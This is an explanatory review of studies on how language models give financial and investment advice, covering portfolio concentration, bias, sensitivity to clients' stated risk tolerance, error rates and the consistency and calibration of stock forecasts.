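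Newer models also recommended concentrated portfolios. Winder and colleagues repeated the first study with GPT-4o (August 2024) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), using 90 prompts. Both models' portfolios again scored above the world fund on the five risks, and they had higher sector concentration and fees than the older models' portfolios. The later portfolios from ChatGPT 5.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were concentrated too, but Carlin and colleagues asked a different question, so their results can't show whether the problem has improved or worsened.

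### How often models recommend AI

The large holdings in Nvidia and other chip companies may reflect a preference for investments in AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models for top-five lists about investments, studies, careers and startups. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which are much newer than those in the portfolio studies. None had web search, and the researchers switched off or minimised reasoning where they could.

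AI appeared in 41% of the investment lists, usually in first place. It appeared in 61% of the lists for careers and about 99% for both studies and startups. The investment questions covered sectors, themes, asset classes, portfolio strategies and long-term investments, but not individual stocks. AI is a natural answer to questions about sectors and themes but an unlikely one for asset classes, where a model would normally list stocks, bonds and property. If AI had appeared in every list of sectors and themes and in no others, its share would have been 40%.

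Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear in such lists. Their evidence of bias comes from salary estimates. When they gave a job an AI-related title and left the other details unchanged, the models' estimates rose by about 10%. In actual records, the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than matching non-AI jobs. A model that overestimates the pay in AI jobs might also overestimate the prospects of AI companies, but the experiment didn't test that.

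The wording of the investment questions may also have increased AI's share. All the questions asked for the top, best or most promising options at the moment, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite other 2026 work in which such wording made models recommend AI more often. People use the same kind of wording when they ask a chatbot for the best stocks to buy now.

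## Does the advice fit the person who asks?

Language models generally adjust their advice to the client, though they sometimes rely too heavily on a single detail. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, by Fieberg and colleagues, found that portfolios from 32 models were generally suitable apart from some home bias. The researchers varied the investor's willingness to take risk, home country, interest in sustainable investing, gender and investment experience. Larger models responded more to these details than smaller ones, and general-purpose models more than fine-tuned ones. The study found no gender discrimination, which does occur among human advisers.

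Researchers include in such profiles what an adviser needs to know, but people who ask a chatbot about their own money often leave out most of that information.

### Advice for questions that people wrote themselves

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write their own prompts. Each person described their finances, then asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to divide their savings between stocks and safer investments. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount.

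The researchers used these prompts to simulate people who start work at 22 with no savings and retire at 65. For each year of a simulated person's life, the program picks a prompt from someone of similar age, income and employment status, replaces the numbers with the simulated person's own and sends it to GPT-5.2. A second model converts the answer into dollar amounts. The program then draws the year's pay, job changes and investment returns at random.

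Following the advice would improve on what many of the respondents were doing. A third of them owned no stocks, and stocks made up about 30% of their savings on average. In the simulation, nearly everyone came to own stocks, mainly through diversified funds, and the average share was about 65%, declining after age 45. Almost everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 by age 30, while over a fifth of the respondents in every age group had less. The simulated outcomes agree with the broad recommendations of life-cycle theory, which economists use to work out how people should spread spending and risk over their lives.

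The comparison favors the chatbot because the simulated people follow every recommendation exactly for decades. The simulation also leaves out housing, insurance and debt management, which affect how much real people can save. When the researchers applied a single answer to each respondent's current finances, the average stock share rose by only about 5 percentage points.

These portfolios look very different from the ones full of chip stocks that Carlin and colleagues collected. Among the simulated people who held individual stocks, those stocks made up only 2% to 3% of savings. The respondents had asked how to divide their savings, not how to beat an index.

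The advice was weaker on the details:

- **Rules of thumb.** About 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. In retirement, more than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, a popular rule, while the life-cycle model almost always called for more. Retirees who followed the chatbot would therefore spend less than they could afford.
- **Job loss.** When a simulated person lost their job, income fell by about half and the recommended spending fell by a similar percentage. In the life-cycle model, spending hardly falls, because people save partly for such emergencies.
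- **Rebalancing.** Suppose someone has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds, and the stocks rise by 20%. Stocks are now 64% of the portfolio, and the owner would have to sell $4,800 of them to return to 60%. GPT-5.2 mostly advised people on where to put new savings and left such changes uncorrected.

Choukhmane and colleagues found similar patterns with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. They had limited GPT-5.2's answers to 200 words, which may have encouraged simple rules.

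### How the user's wording changes the advice

Some of these weaknesses came from the prompts. Choukhmane and colleagues tried a structured prompt that listed the person's finances, gave assumptions about returns and taxes, and told the model to act as a professional trained in life-cycle planning. The model then relied less on round numbers and recommended a smaller cut in spending after a job loss, but it still didn't rebalance. Adding the missing financial details to people's own prompts made much less difference, so the instruction to plan over a lifetime probably mattered more than the extra numbers.

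This fits Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026), which reports that finance experts think AI works best for very basic questions and for expert users who supply a lot of data in a detailed prompt. Most people's questions fall somewhere in between.

GPT-5.2 often responded sensibly to what people mentioned. When a prompt brought up inflation or a possible recession, it recommended a saving rate about 4 percentage points higher and a stock share about 2 points lower. But prompts differed between groups in ways that affected the advice. Simulated people who used prompts by respondents with no experience of AI financial advice had 5.7% less wealth at age 60, almost entirely because the recommended saving rate was lower. With prompts by women, wealth was 4.1% lower than with prompts by men, mainly because the recommended stock share was lower.

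To find out why, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman". Prompts written by women lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by 0.96 percentage points in that year, whichever label they carried. The label "I am a woman" lowered it by another 0.54 points. About two-thirds of the gap therefore came from what people wrote and one-third from the model's reaction to their gender. Labels for race had essentially no effect.

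The second part, a gender gap of half a percentage point, is small, but it conflicts with Fieberg and colleagues' finding that models don't discriminate by gender. A study with 64 profiles could easily miss an effect that small. Foltyn and Olsson, cited by Choukhmane and colleagues, found an average gap of 1.8 points across 33 models, so a small gender gap seems more likely than none.

### How much of the portfolio depends on one answer

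Stated risk tolerance predicts the models' recommendations far better than gender does. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented clients and a menu of 20 investment products. They then trained simpler statistical models to predict the recommendations from the clients' details and measured how much each detail contributed to the prediction. For most of the OpenAI models, stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Age and investment period carried far less, and income carried almost none. The weight was spread more evenly for GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four.

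Ross and Lo summarise this in a concentration score, the sum of the squares of each detail's share of the weight. The score is 1 when one detail has all the weight. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for its stock allocation. One detail with 88% of the weight would add 0.88² = 0.77 to the score, which leaves very little for the other details to contribute.

A suitable portfolio should reflect the client's risk tolerance, though nobody knows exactly how much weight that tolerance deserves. Ross and Lo argue only that no sensible rule would depend almost entirely on one detail about the client. A 30-year-old and a 70-year-old who both describe themselves as aggressive investors, for example, have very different amounts of time to recover from a crash. Web search made portfolios more diversified, but it also made the GPT-5.4 models' recommendations for different clients more alike.

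A user who says nothing about risk gets advice based on the model's default risk profile. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) found that GPT's default was moderately aggressive and varied the most, Gemini's was moderately risky and very consistent, and Llama's was more cautious. All three adjusted when the researchers described the investor, but to different degrees.

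### The same household, asked twice

Relying on a person's answer to the risk question can do damage because people don't always give the same answer. The US Survey of Consumer Finances asked the same households the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009. It offered four statements, ranging from being unwilling to take any financial risks to taking substantial risks for substantial returns. In households where the same person answered both times, 41% chose a different statement the second time.

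Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used these answers to test seven models in October 2026. They drew 800 of the households and wrote a short profile of each, with the client's age, education, income, net worth, financial assets and risk answer. Each model recommended a percentage to hold in stocks, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer. Everything else in the profile stayed the same. These are the average changes in the recommended stock share, in percentage points:

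| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

Repeating the same prompt barely changed the advice, so nearly all of the variation came from the answer about risk. For a household with $37,000 in financial assets, a change of 30 percentage points would move $11,100 into or out of stocks.

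The models were asked only for a number, which probably helps explain why their repeated answers agreed so closely. Written advice varied more in the study by Choukhmane and colleagues, where recommendations from repeated prompts had a typical standard deviation of 6.5 points. How much a model's choice of individual stocks varies across repeated prompts is a separate question.

The most cautious answer had an especially strong effect. In a further test with a scale from 0 to 10, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 clients who answered 0, whatever their age or wealth.

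Younger clients received the least stable advice. The average change was 20.4 points for households under 40 and 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models reacted more strongly when they did. At the top of the 0 to 10 scale, the models recommended an average of 85% in stocks for clients under 40 but only 55% for those 60 and over, so the advice had less room to change when an older client's answer changed.

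The financial crisis of 2008 fell between the two interviews and may have given some people good reason to change their attitudes. Bakshi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 171 people in Basel and Berlin who had rated their willingness to take risks twice, six months apart and with no crisis in between. The advice still changed by 11.2 to 17.7 points on average.

### How much weight should the answer get?

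An adviser who knows that an answer is unreliable should give it less weight and rely more on other facts about the client. Bakshi and colleagues calculate how much less with a formula from classical test theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's true attitude from random error in their answers:

Weight = (reliability − share predictable from other facts) / (1 − share predictable from other facts)

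Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in attitude. Bakshi and colleagues estimate it at 0.47, the correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers. Facts such as age and income predict 0.21 of the variation, so an adviser knows that part without asking. The answer adds the remaining 0.79, of which 0.47 − 0.21 = 0.26 is real attitude and the other 0.53 is noise:

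Weight = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.26 / 0.79 = 0.33

Suppose the statements are numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk). If a client's other facts predict a 2 and the client chooses 3, the best estimate of their attitude is 2 + 0.33 × (3 − 2) = 2.33. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its recommended stock share by about 27 points for each step on this scale. Giving the client's answer a weight of 0.33 would reduce that change to about 9 points.

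The models might already have been discounting people's answers to the risk question, so the researchers told them that these answers are very reliable. Five models reacted to the risk answer about as strongly as before, which suggests that they had been taking it at face value. The two Claude models reacted more strongly, so they may have been discounting it a little. The models' advice changed 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as the formula would allow.

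That comparison assumes that a model told to trust the answer adjusts the portfolio as it would for the client's true attitude. Bakshi and colleagues cannot verify this, because a model might ignore the instruction or overreact to it. The formula also treats every change between the two interviews as noise. If some of the changes were real, the answer is more reliable than 0.47 and should get more weight. At a reliability of 0.8, which is higher than in any study of a single risk question that the researchers know of, the weight rises to 0.75. Six models would still react 1.3 to 1.5 times too strongly, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be close to the right level.

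The factor of about three would also apply to any adviser, human or AI, who takes the answer at face value, because such an adviser reacts 1 / 0.33 times as strongly as the formula allows. The study measured only recommendations, so it doesn't show that the unstable advice harmed anyone.

### A warning helps less than a question

The easiest remedy is to warn the model. Bakshi and colleagues added a note that answers to the risk question are not very reliable and that about 4 in 10 people choose a different statement a couple of years later. The note made the advice steadier in most models but had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol. In four of the models, the weight on the answer fell to between 37% and 46% of its previous level, close to the 33% in the formula.

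But the models did not use the other facts about the client as the formula requires. They gave more weight to age and moved everyone towards a moderate portfolio. Clients who had said they would take no financial risk got an average of 22% in stocks instead of 4%, while the two groups most willing to take risk got 6 to 8 percentage points less. If the cautious clients meant what they said, the models overrode a preference that suitable advice should respect.

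Asking the client worked much better. The researchers tested this with 200 of the households. They showed the models the 2007 answer as the client's previous answer, along with a new answer one step away. The adviser then asked a fixed question about the difference. In one version the client replied that they had picked the wrong statement, and in the other that they had changed their mind.

| Method | Change in stock share when the new answer was a mistake | Response to a real change of mind, compared with advising at once |
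|---|---|---|
| Advise at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Add the warning | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Ask the client first | 1.9 points | 112% |

The warning made the models less responsive to both mistakes and real changes because, unlike the question, it gave them no way to tell the two apart.

The result is close to a best case, because a client who says "I picked the wrong statement" has told the model which answer to use. Real clients may be vaguer. Someone who feels nervous after a bad week in the market may sincerely confirm the more cautious answer and regret it a month later. Averaging the answers to several questions could help with such moods. If three questions measured the same attitude equally well, each with a reliability of 0.47, their average would have a reliability of (3 × 0.47) / (1 + 2 × 0.47) = 0.73. The researchers did not test this with a proper questionnaire. When they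 added three questions about specific investments instead, the models mostly became more cautious.

The researchers also supplied the question, and a chatbot may not think to ask it. But when Which?, a UK consumer group, tested five chatbots, they were generally quite good at asking about personal circumstances when an answer depended on them, such as when a user asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage. However, noticing that information is missing is easier than noticing that a client's answer may be unreliable.

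### Compared with human advisers

Human advisers also respond to what clients say about risk, but apparently less than models do. Bakshi and colleagues cite 2026 work by Rumpf and colleagues in which a model's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as advice from professional and lay advisers. But human advisers can tailor their advice too little. Bakshi and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that Canadian advisers often gave similar portfolios to clients with different profiles.

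Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, gave 190 professional advisers the same ten fictional clients and asked them to choose one of seven portfolios for each, from 1 (lowest risk) to 7 (highest). ChatGPT and Gemini then did the same task. The professionals' average choice was 3.68. When the prompt contained only the client's details, ChatGPT's average was 0.19 lower and Gemini's was 1.15 lower.

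The professionals' advice was biased toward their own portfolios. Those who held more stocks tended to have real clients who held more stocks, and those with riskier portfolios were more likely to recommend the riskiest options to the fictional clients. ChatGPT showed essentially no such pattern when the prompt described a human adviser and that adviser's portfolio. Gemini did, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers removed the adviser's details from the prompt.

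Baeckström and Matkovskyy conclude that the models' caution would cost clients money. They estimate that someone who invested $100,000 would have $49,000 less after 20 years with Gemini's recommendations and $7,900 less with ChatGPT's. Elsewhere they put the loss at about 1% to 7% of final wealth, which is hard to reconcile with the Gemini figure, because $49,000 is 7% only if the investor would otherwise have ended up with $700,000. Both estimates depend on assumed future returns.

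It is also unclear whether the models were too cautious or the advisers too bold, since the fictional clients had no correct portfolio. The advisers worked in private banking with very wealthy clients and answered the survey in late 2019 and early 2020, during a long rise in share prices. Choukhmane and colleagues found that a model would lead people to hold more stocks. Their finding is compatible with this result because they compared the model's advice with what ordinary people owned, and many of those people owned no stocks.

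### Questions with a right answer

Some advice is wrong for any client because it contains an error about a rule or a figure. In September 2026, news outlets reported that AI models make mistakes in 57% of their answers to financial questions, a figure from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn is a UK company that sells AI to financial advice firms, so it benefits if people believe that general chatbots are not good enough. It asked 18 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, 121 questions. These covered areas such as pensions, tax, debt and savings, so the result is weak evidence about how well the models choose stocks.

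Saturn ran every question five times and passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). A fairly good model can often fail such a strict test. If an answer needs five points and a model has an independent 85% chance of including each one correctly, it will pass only 0.85⁵ ≈ 44% of the time.

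Incomplete answers made up more than half of the failures. Another 6.1% of the failures, or about 3.5% of all answers, involved invented rules. "Wrong or incomplete 57% of the time" is therefore a fairer description than "wrong 57% of the time", although leaving out a deadline can do as much harm as a false statement.

The failure rate varied a great deal with the question and the model:

| Group | Share of answers that failed |
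|---|---|
| Easiest questions | 46% |
| Hardest questions | 88% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning | 39% |
| Worst model, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% |

People who can't afford an adviser are more likely to use a free model, so they may get the least reliable answers. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* describes some of the most serious mistakes, including a pension tax error by Claude Haiku 4.5 that could have led to a £17,500 charge. Other answers recommended that people in debt pay off their highest-interest loans before rent and council tax. This is a sensible way to save on interest for someone who can pay all their bills, but someone already behind on rent could be evicted.

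## Are the answers consistent and the confidence justified?

Language models often change their investment advice when someone repeats a question, and in the few tests of their stock forecasts they were mostly overconfident. The advice can change for several reasons. Suppose someone asks for five stocks on Monday and again on Tuesday, and two of the names are different. The model may have picked different words by chance, or the user may have worded the question differently. The company may have moved the chatbot to a new model overnight. If the user switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, the two providers' models may disagree. Researchers separate these causes by changing one at a time.

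### Asking the same question again

Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaForgeBench*, measured the effect of chance with simulated Bitcoin trading. Six models received Bitcoin's daily prices and some standard technical indicators for 2025 and answered "buy", "hold" or "sell" for each day. A "buy" put all the money into Bitcoin, a "sell" moved it all into cash, and a "hold" changed nothing. Each model went through the year five times at a temperature of 0 and five times at 0.7, always with the same prompts. The table gives the share of days on which two runs of the same model agreed:

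| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 71% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36–48% | 32–41% |

Elsewhere the paper puts Gemini 3 Pro's average agreement at about 60%, which would still be the lowest of the six.

The higher figures partly reflect chance agreement, because the models mostly answered "hold". GPT-5.2 did so on about 80% of days. If two unrelated runs each hold on 80% of days, buy on 10% and sell on 10%, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of days by chance.

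Two runs can also give the same answer while holding different investments. If one run sells and the other doesn't, both may then answer "hold" for two weeks, one entirely in cash and the other entirely in Bitcoin. This helps explain why the returns varied so much. At a temperature of 0, GPT-5.2's five runs ranged from a gain of about 5% to a loss of about 20%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranged from a gain of 10% to a loss of 30%.

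In theory, a temperature of 0 removes the variation, but computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can differ slightly between runs. If "buy" and "hold" are almost tied, that small difference can change the answer.

These returns come from a year of linked decisions, so they exaggerate the problem for an ordinary user who asks a chatbot for advice once. They are also returns on Bitcoin, but an older test used stocks. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Volatility*, Yu (2023) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 label 216,737 headlines about S&P 500 companies as positive, neutral or negative, with three runs at each setting. Some labels changed between runs even at a temperature of 0. Yu then simulated trading on the labels from October 2021 to September 2023. Llama 2's average total return was almost the same at temperatures of 0 and 1 (8.5% and 8.8%), but the standard deviation between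 runs rose from 0.25 to 2.7 percentage points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of that spread.

*AlphaForgeBench* also had the models write trading rules as code instead of deciding day by day. Average results then barely depended on the temperature. Code makes the same decision every time it runs on the same data, although a model may write different code the next time someone asks.

### Rewording the question or changing the model

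Chance and wording both affect which stocks a model picks. Chon, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Multifaceted variability in LLM-driven stock recommendations*, asked ChatGPT and Claude the same questions repeatedly, reworded questions with the same intent, and questions under different system prompts. They found statistically significant variation in all three cases. The variation is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of the sample, but it may be too small to matter to an investor.

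They suggest keeping only the stocks that appear frequently across repeated and reworded questions. This should make the list more stable, but not necessarily better, since a stock may keep appearing simply because the company is famous. Microsoft, which was in about 83% of GPT-4o's stock lists in the study by Zhi and colleagues, would easily pass such a filter. The portfolios that Chon and colleagues examined also struggled to beat the market consistently after adjusting for risk.

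Even the order in which two assets are named can affect which one a model chooses. In *The Hidden Beta in LLM Recommendations*, Brassart and Edelstein had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 choose between pairs of assets, such as the S&P 500 and copper, using made-up figures and a short narrative about each. The models favoured whichever asset came first in 15% of cases, though Claude Opus 4.7 did so in only 5%.

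The type of document had a larger effect. When the prompt asked for a committee note, the models followed the Sharpe ratio in 90% of cases, but when it asked for a risk memo, they followed the narrative in 63.5%. Some of this difference is defensible, since a risk memo should probably give more weight to a story about what could go wrong. There is no similar reason for the order of the names to matter. The experiment was small and compared whole asset classes instead of individual stocks, and Hafnium, the firm that ran it, works on measuring these sensitivities.

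The effect of a new model version is harder to isolate, because a company can change the search tools and the system prompt at the same time. Newer versions don't necessarily give safer advice. Gies Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026) describes a follow-up study that found the later version was better at mathematics but had the same financial risks. Two models from one provider can also differ in consistency. In the Bitcoin test, Gemini 3 Flash's answers agreed with each other far more often than those of the larger Gemini 3 Pro.

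### One household, seven chatbots

People may get different advice if they ask the same question of a different provider. Researchers at the University of Georgia gave ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity the same three scenarios, changing only the person's race and gender. The scenarios were about emergency savings for a family with an income of $100,000, how a 30-year-old who wanted to take little risk should invest $300,000, and how much a retired person should withdraw from savings each year.

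Peat (2026), in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, reports that Claude recommended $37,500 in emergency savings, about $10,000 more than the average of the other chatbots. In the investment scenario, Gemini advised the person to see a financial professional instead of giving an amount. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans than for men and white people.

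Peat's account doesn't mention repeated runs of the same question. If there were none, some of these differences could be chance, because a chatbot might recommend a different amount if the same person asked twice. This concern applies most to the differences by race and gender, because they come from comparing a single chatbot's answers.

All seven chatbots recommended withdrawing 4% of retirement savings a year. Their agreement is weak evidence that 4% is right for a particular person, because this popular rule probably appeared many times in the training data of every model.

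### Six models on the same headlines

Models from different providers also give different answers about what the same news means for a stock. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) collected headlines about US companies from January 2023 to December 2024 and gave them to models from six providers: those behind ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude, plus Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral. Each model classified each headline as good, bad or unknown for the share price over the next day, week and month, and gave a score from 0 to 100 and a short explanation. The researchers set the temperature to 0 to limit random variation.

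One headline reported that the cinema chain AMC was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture and would license its brand there instead. The models read it very differently:

| Forecast | Good | Bad | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next day | Copilot, Claude, Llama, Mistral | ChatGPT, Gemini | None |
| Next month | ChatGPT, Gemini | Mistral | Copilot, Claude, Llama |

ChatGPT and Copilot gave opposite answers for the next day, even though both use models from OpenAI. The headline supports both answers, because the sale brings in cash now but gives up some future revenue.

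Across all the headlines, the standard deviation between providers was 12% to 39% of the average answer, depending on the measure and the forecast period. The models disagreed most in their forecasts for the next week. For forecasts of a day or a week, they disagreed less about complex headlines than about simple ones, perhaps because longer headlines leave less to guess.

Cheng and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects different reasoning rather than noise, because the models' explanations identified different causes and effects in the same news. This is plausible, but each model wrote its explanation after its verdict, so the explanation may justify the answer rather than show how the model reached it.

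The disagreement also predicted trading volume and returns. When it was one standard deviation higher, trading volume was 4.6% higher the next day, relative to its usual level. Small investors bought and sold more, with little change in the balance between the two. Returns on the first day were no different, but over the rest of the week they were 0.12% lower.

The explanation for the lower returns comes from the economist Edward Miller. Suppose half of investors think a stock is worth $12 and half think it is worth $8. If the pessimists can't easily bet against it, they stay out of the market, and the optimists push the price towards $12. The price then tends to fall as the facts become clearer.

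A headline that divides language models may also divide people, so the models' disagreement could simply reflect disagreement that would exist without them. Cheng and colleagues tested this by looking at unexpected ChatGPT outages, when fewer investors could consult it. The link between disagreement and later returns was 67% weaker during outages. This suggests that investors' use of chatbots contributes to the link, though other things may also differ on those days.

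An individual investor can't do much with a difference of 0.12%. If each trade costs 0.05%, buying and selling would use up most of it. But the investor can use disagreement between two chatbots as a sign that a headline may well be ambiguous, and that the first chatbot's confident answer was only one reasonable reading.

### What does "70% confident" mean?

A forecast is easier to judge when it comes with a probability. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of its forecasts made with 70% confidence come true. Suppose a model gives each of ten stocks a 70% chance of rising, and only five rise. Its average confidence was 70% and its accuracy was 50%, so it was overconfident by 20 percentage points.

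The Brier score measures this kind of forecast with a single number. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the result, where a rise counts as 1 and a fall as 0:

Brier score = [5 × (0.7 − 1)² + 5 × (0.7 − 0)²] / 10 = (0.45 + 2.45) / 10 = 0.29

Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 without knowing anything about the stocks, so this model did worse than that. If seven of the ten stocks had risen, its score would have been 0.21. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests models on questions from a prediction market, gives 0.15 to 0.20 as the typical range for the best human forecasters. But those forecasters were predicting events such as elections, and share prices may be harder to predict.

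Ten forecasts are too few to show that a model is badly calibrated. Even if every stock had an independent 70% chance of rising, five or fewer of the ten would rise about 15% of the time. Stocks also tend to rise and fall together, so ten forecasts for the same week provide less evidence than ten for separate weeks. A proper test needs hundreds of forecasts spread over a long period.

### Few tests of confidence in stock forecasts

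Few researchers have measured how well calibrated language models are about stocks. The main studies from 2025 and 2026 cover periods of a month or less, but many people who ask a chatbot for advice plan to hold the stock for years.

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for a stock, without the company's name, and asked for an expected return and a range that should contain the actual return 80% of the time. Across 500 such cases, the range contained the actual return only about 69% of the time. A very simple method, cutting off the highest and lowest tenth of the stock's past returns, gave a range that contained the actual return 78% of the time.

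The actual return was above GPT-4o's range in 19% of cases and below it in 11%, when each should have been 10%. Yet its average forecast was too high, at 2.0% a month compared with an actual average of 1.12%. The model overestimated returns in a typical month but also underestimated how often a stock makes a very large gain.

Newer models can be overconfident too. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, tested three commercial "decision models" on news about S&P 500 companies from January to July 2026. These language models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, and their vendors describe the probabilities as calibrated. The researchers fixed their analysis before looking at the 2026 results. They found that the probabilities overstated the models' accuracy. Chatbots such as ChatGPT work differently, so they may be more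 or less overconfident.

### Can confidence separate good forecasts from bad ones?

An overconfident model could still be useful if its more confident forecasts were right more often. An investor could then follow only the most confident ones, without taking the stated percentages literally.

The evidence is mixed and depends partly on how confidence is measured. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, had GPT-4o classify 100,000 news items as positive or negative for a company's share price. They compared the probability the model assigned to its answer before the program picked a word with the number the model wrote when asked how confident it was.

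GPT-4o was right more often when its internal probability was high. It correctly predicted the direction of that day's price move 64.7% of the time in the fifth of cases where this probability was highest, compared with about 51% in the fifth where it was lowest. In a related trading simulation, choosing trades by internal probability improved the results, but choosing them by stated confidence did not.

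The answer can also influence the stated confidence, because the model writes the answer first. When the researchers repeated the question for the same news item, the model sometimes answered "positive" and sometimes "negative", and its stated confidence was about 3 percentage points higher after "positive". Chatbot users see only the stated confidence, which is the less useful of the two measures.

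Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026), in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, had less success even with internal probabilities. They tested open models on news about Nasdaq-100 companies, using data from 2021 to correct the models' confidence and data from 2022 and 2023 to check the result. The correction replaces each confidence level with the model's 2021 accuracy at that level, so 90% becomes 53% if forecasts made with 90% confidence came true 53% of the time. The corrected confidence was more realistic but barely separated right forecasts from wrong ones.

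Correcting the percentages can't solve that problem, because it leaves the forecasts in the same order. Singh and Rezaeimanesh also derive a limit on what anyone can gain by following only the most confident share of forecasts:

Largest possible gain in accuracy = spread × √((1 − share) / share)

The spread is the standard deviation of the model's true accuracy across its confidence levels. If the spread is 2 percentage points and an investor follows only the most confident half of the forecasts, the square root is 1, so accuracy can rise by at most 2 points, for example from 51% to 53%.

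Differences in the models and companies tested could explain why the internal probabilities worked better in GPT-4o. Singh and Rezaeimanesh tested them on two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, and only on large companies. The trading gains in the GPT-4o study were strongest for small companies that few analysts and journalists follow, whose share prices may take longer to reflect news.

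Investing more because a chatbot sounds sure would be risky. Singh and Rezaeimanesh simulated this by making each position larger when the model stated more confidence. In the worst case, a portfolio took on 2.8 times its intended risk. A model can also state a reasonable probability but make a choice that doesn't fit it, as in Zheng's investment game.

### When three models all say "buy"

If one model's confidence is a poor guide, agreement between several models might seem a better one. Three advisers who make independent mistakes are more reliable together than alone, because one adviser's mistake can be outvoted by the other two. With an accuracy of p each, the majority is right with this probability:

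Majority accuracy = 3p² − 2p³

Zhang collected daily stock recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When all three models each made a buy or sell recommendation on the same stock, they were right on average about 60.1% of the time. A recommendation counted as right if the price moved in the recommended direction over roughly the next month. If three advisers with that accuracy were independent, their majority vote would be right 64.9% of the time. The models' majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, so voting did not improve accuracy.

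The models were almost always right or wrong together. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which Zhang converts into an effective number of independent voters:

Effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2 × error correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03

The models' errors are correlated almost entirely because the models gave the same answers. In calm markets, 97.0% of these three-way recommendations were unanimous buys. When all three recommend buying and the price falls, all three are wrong, whatever their reasons. Three careful analysts who agreed on 97% of stocks would have nearly the same error correlation as three programs that print "buy" for every stock. The correlation therefore can't show whether the models share a flaw or have each recognised the same good stocks.

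The 97.0% also leaves out much of the disagreement, because Zhang did not count "hold" as a recommendation. All three models recommended buying or selling the same stock on the same day only 189 times, while Claude made 1,109 recommendations. In most of the 205 cases where DeepSeek recommended selling, at least one of the other models must have made no buy or sell recommendation for that stock.

This helps reconcile Zhang's result with that of Cheng and colleagues. Models can differ on how good a headline is, or whether its effect will last a month, and still all recommend a famous technology company.

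Unanimous buys did slightly better than average. In calm markets the price rose after 61.9% of them, compared with 53.2% for all the stocks and days in the data. But there were only 97 such cases. Chance alone would typically move the result by about 5 percentage points even if the cases were independent, and they weren't, because many covered the same weeks. The data also come from a single author, who chose mostly technology stocks and added some along the way.

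### What a second answer can tell an investor

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how much of its answer is due to chance. If a stock appears in only one list out of ten, the recommendation is unstable and the investor should give it little weight. A stock that appears in all ten is a stable recommendation, but it may still be wrong.

Averaging many answers reduces random error but not bias. Suppose a model's forecasts of a stock's return average 2.0% a month when a realistic figure is 1.1%, and single forecasts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The average of 100 forecasts has a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, but it is still about 0.9 points too high.

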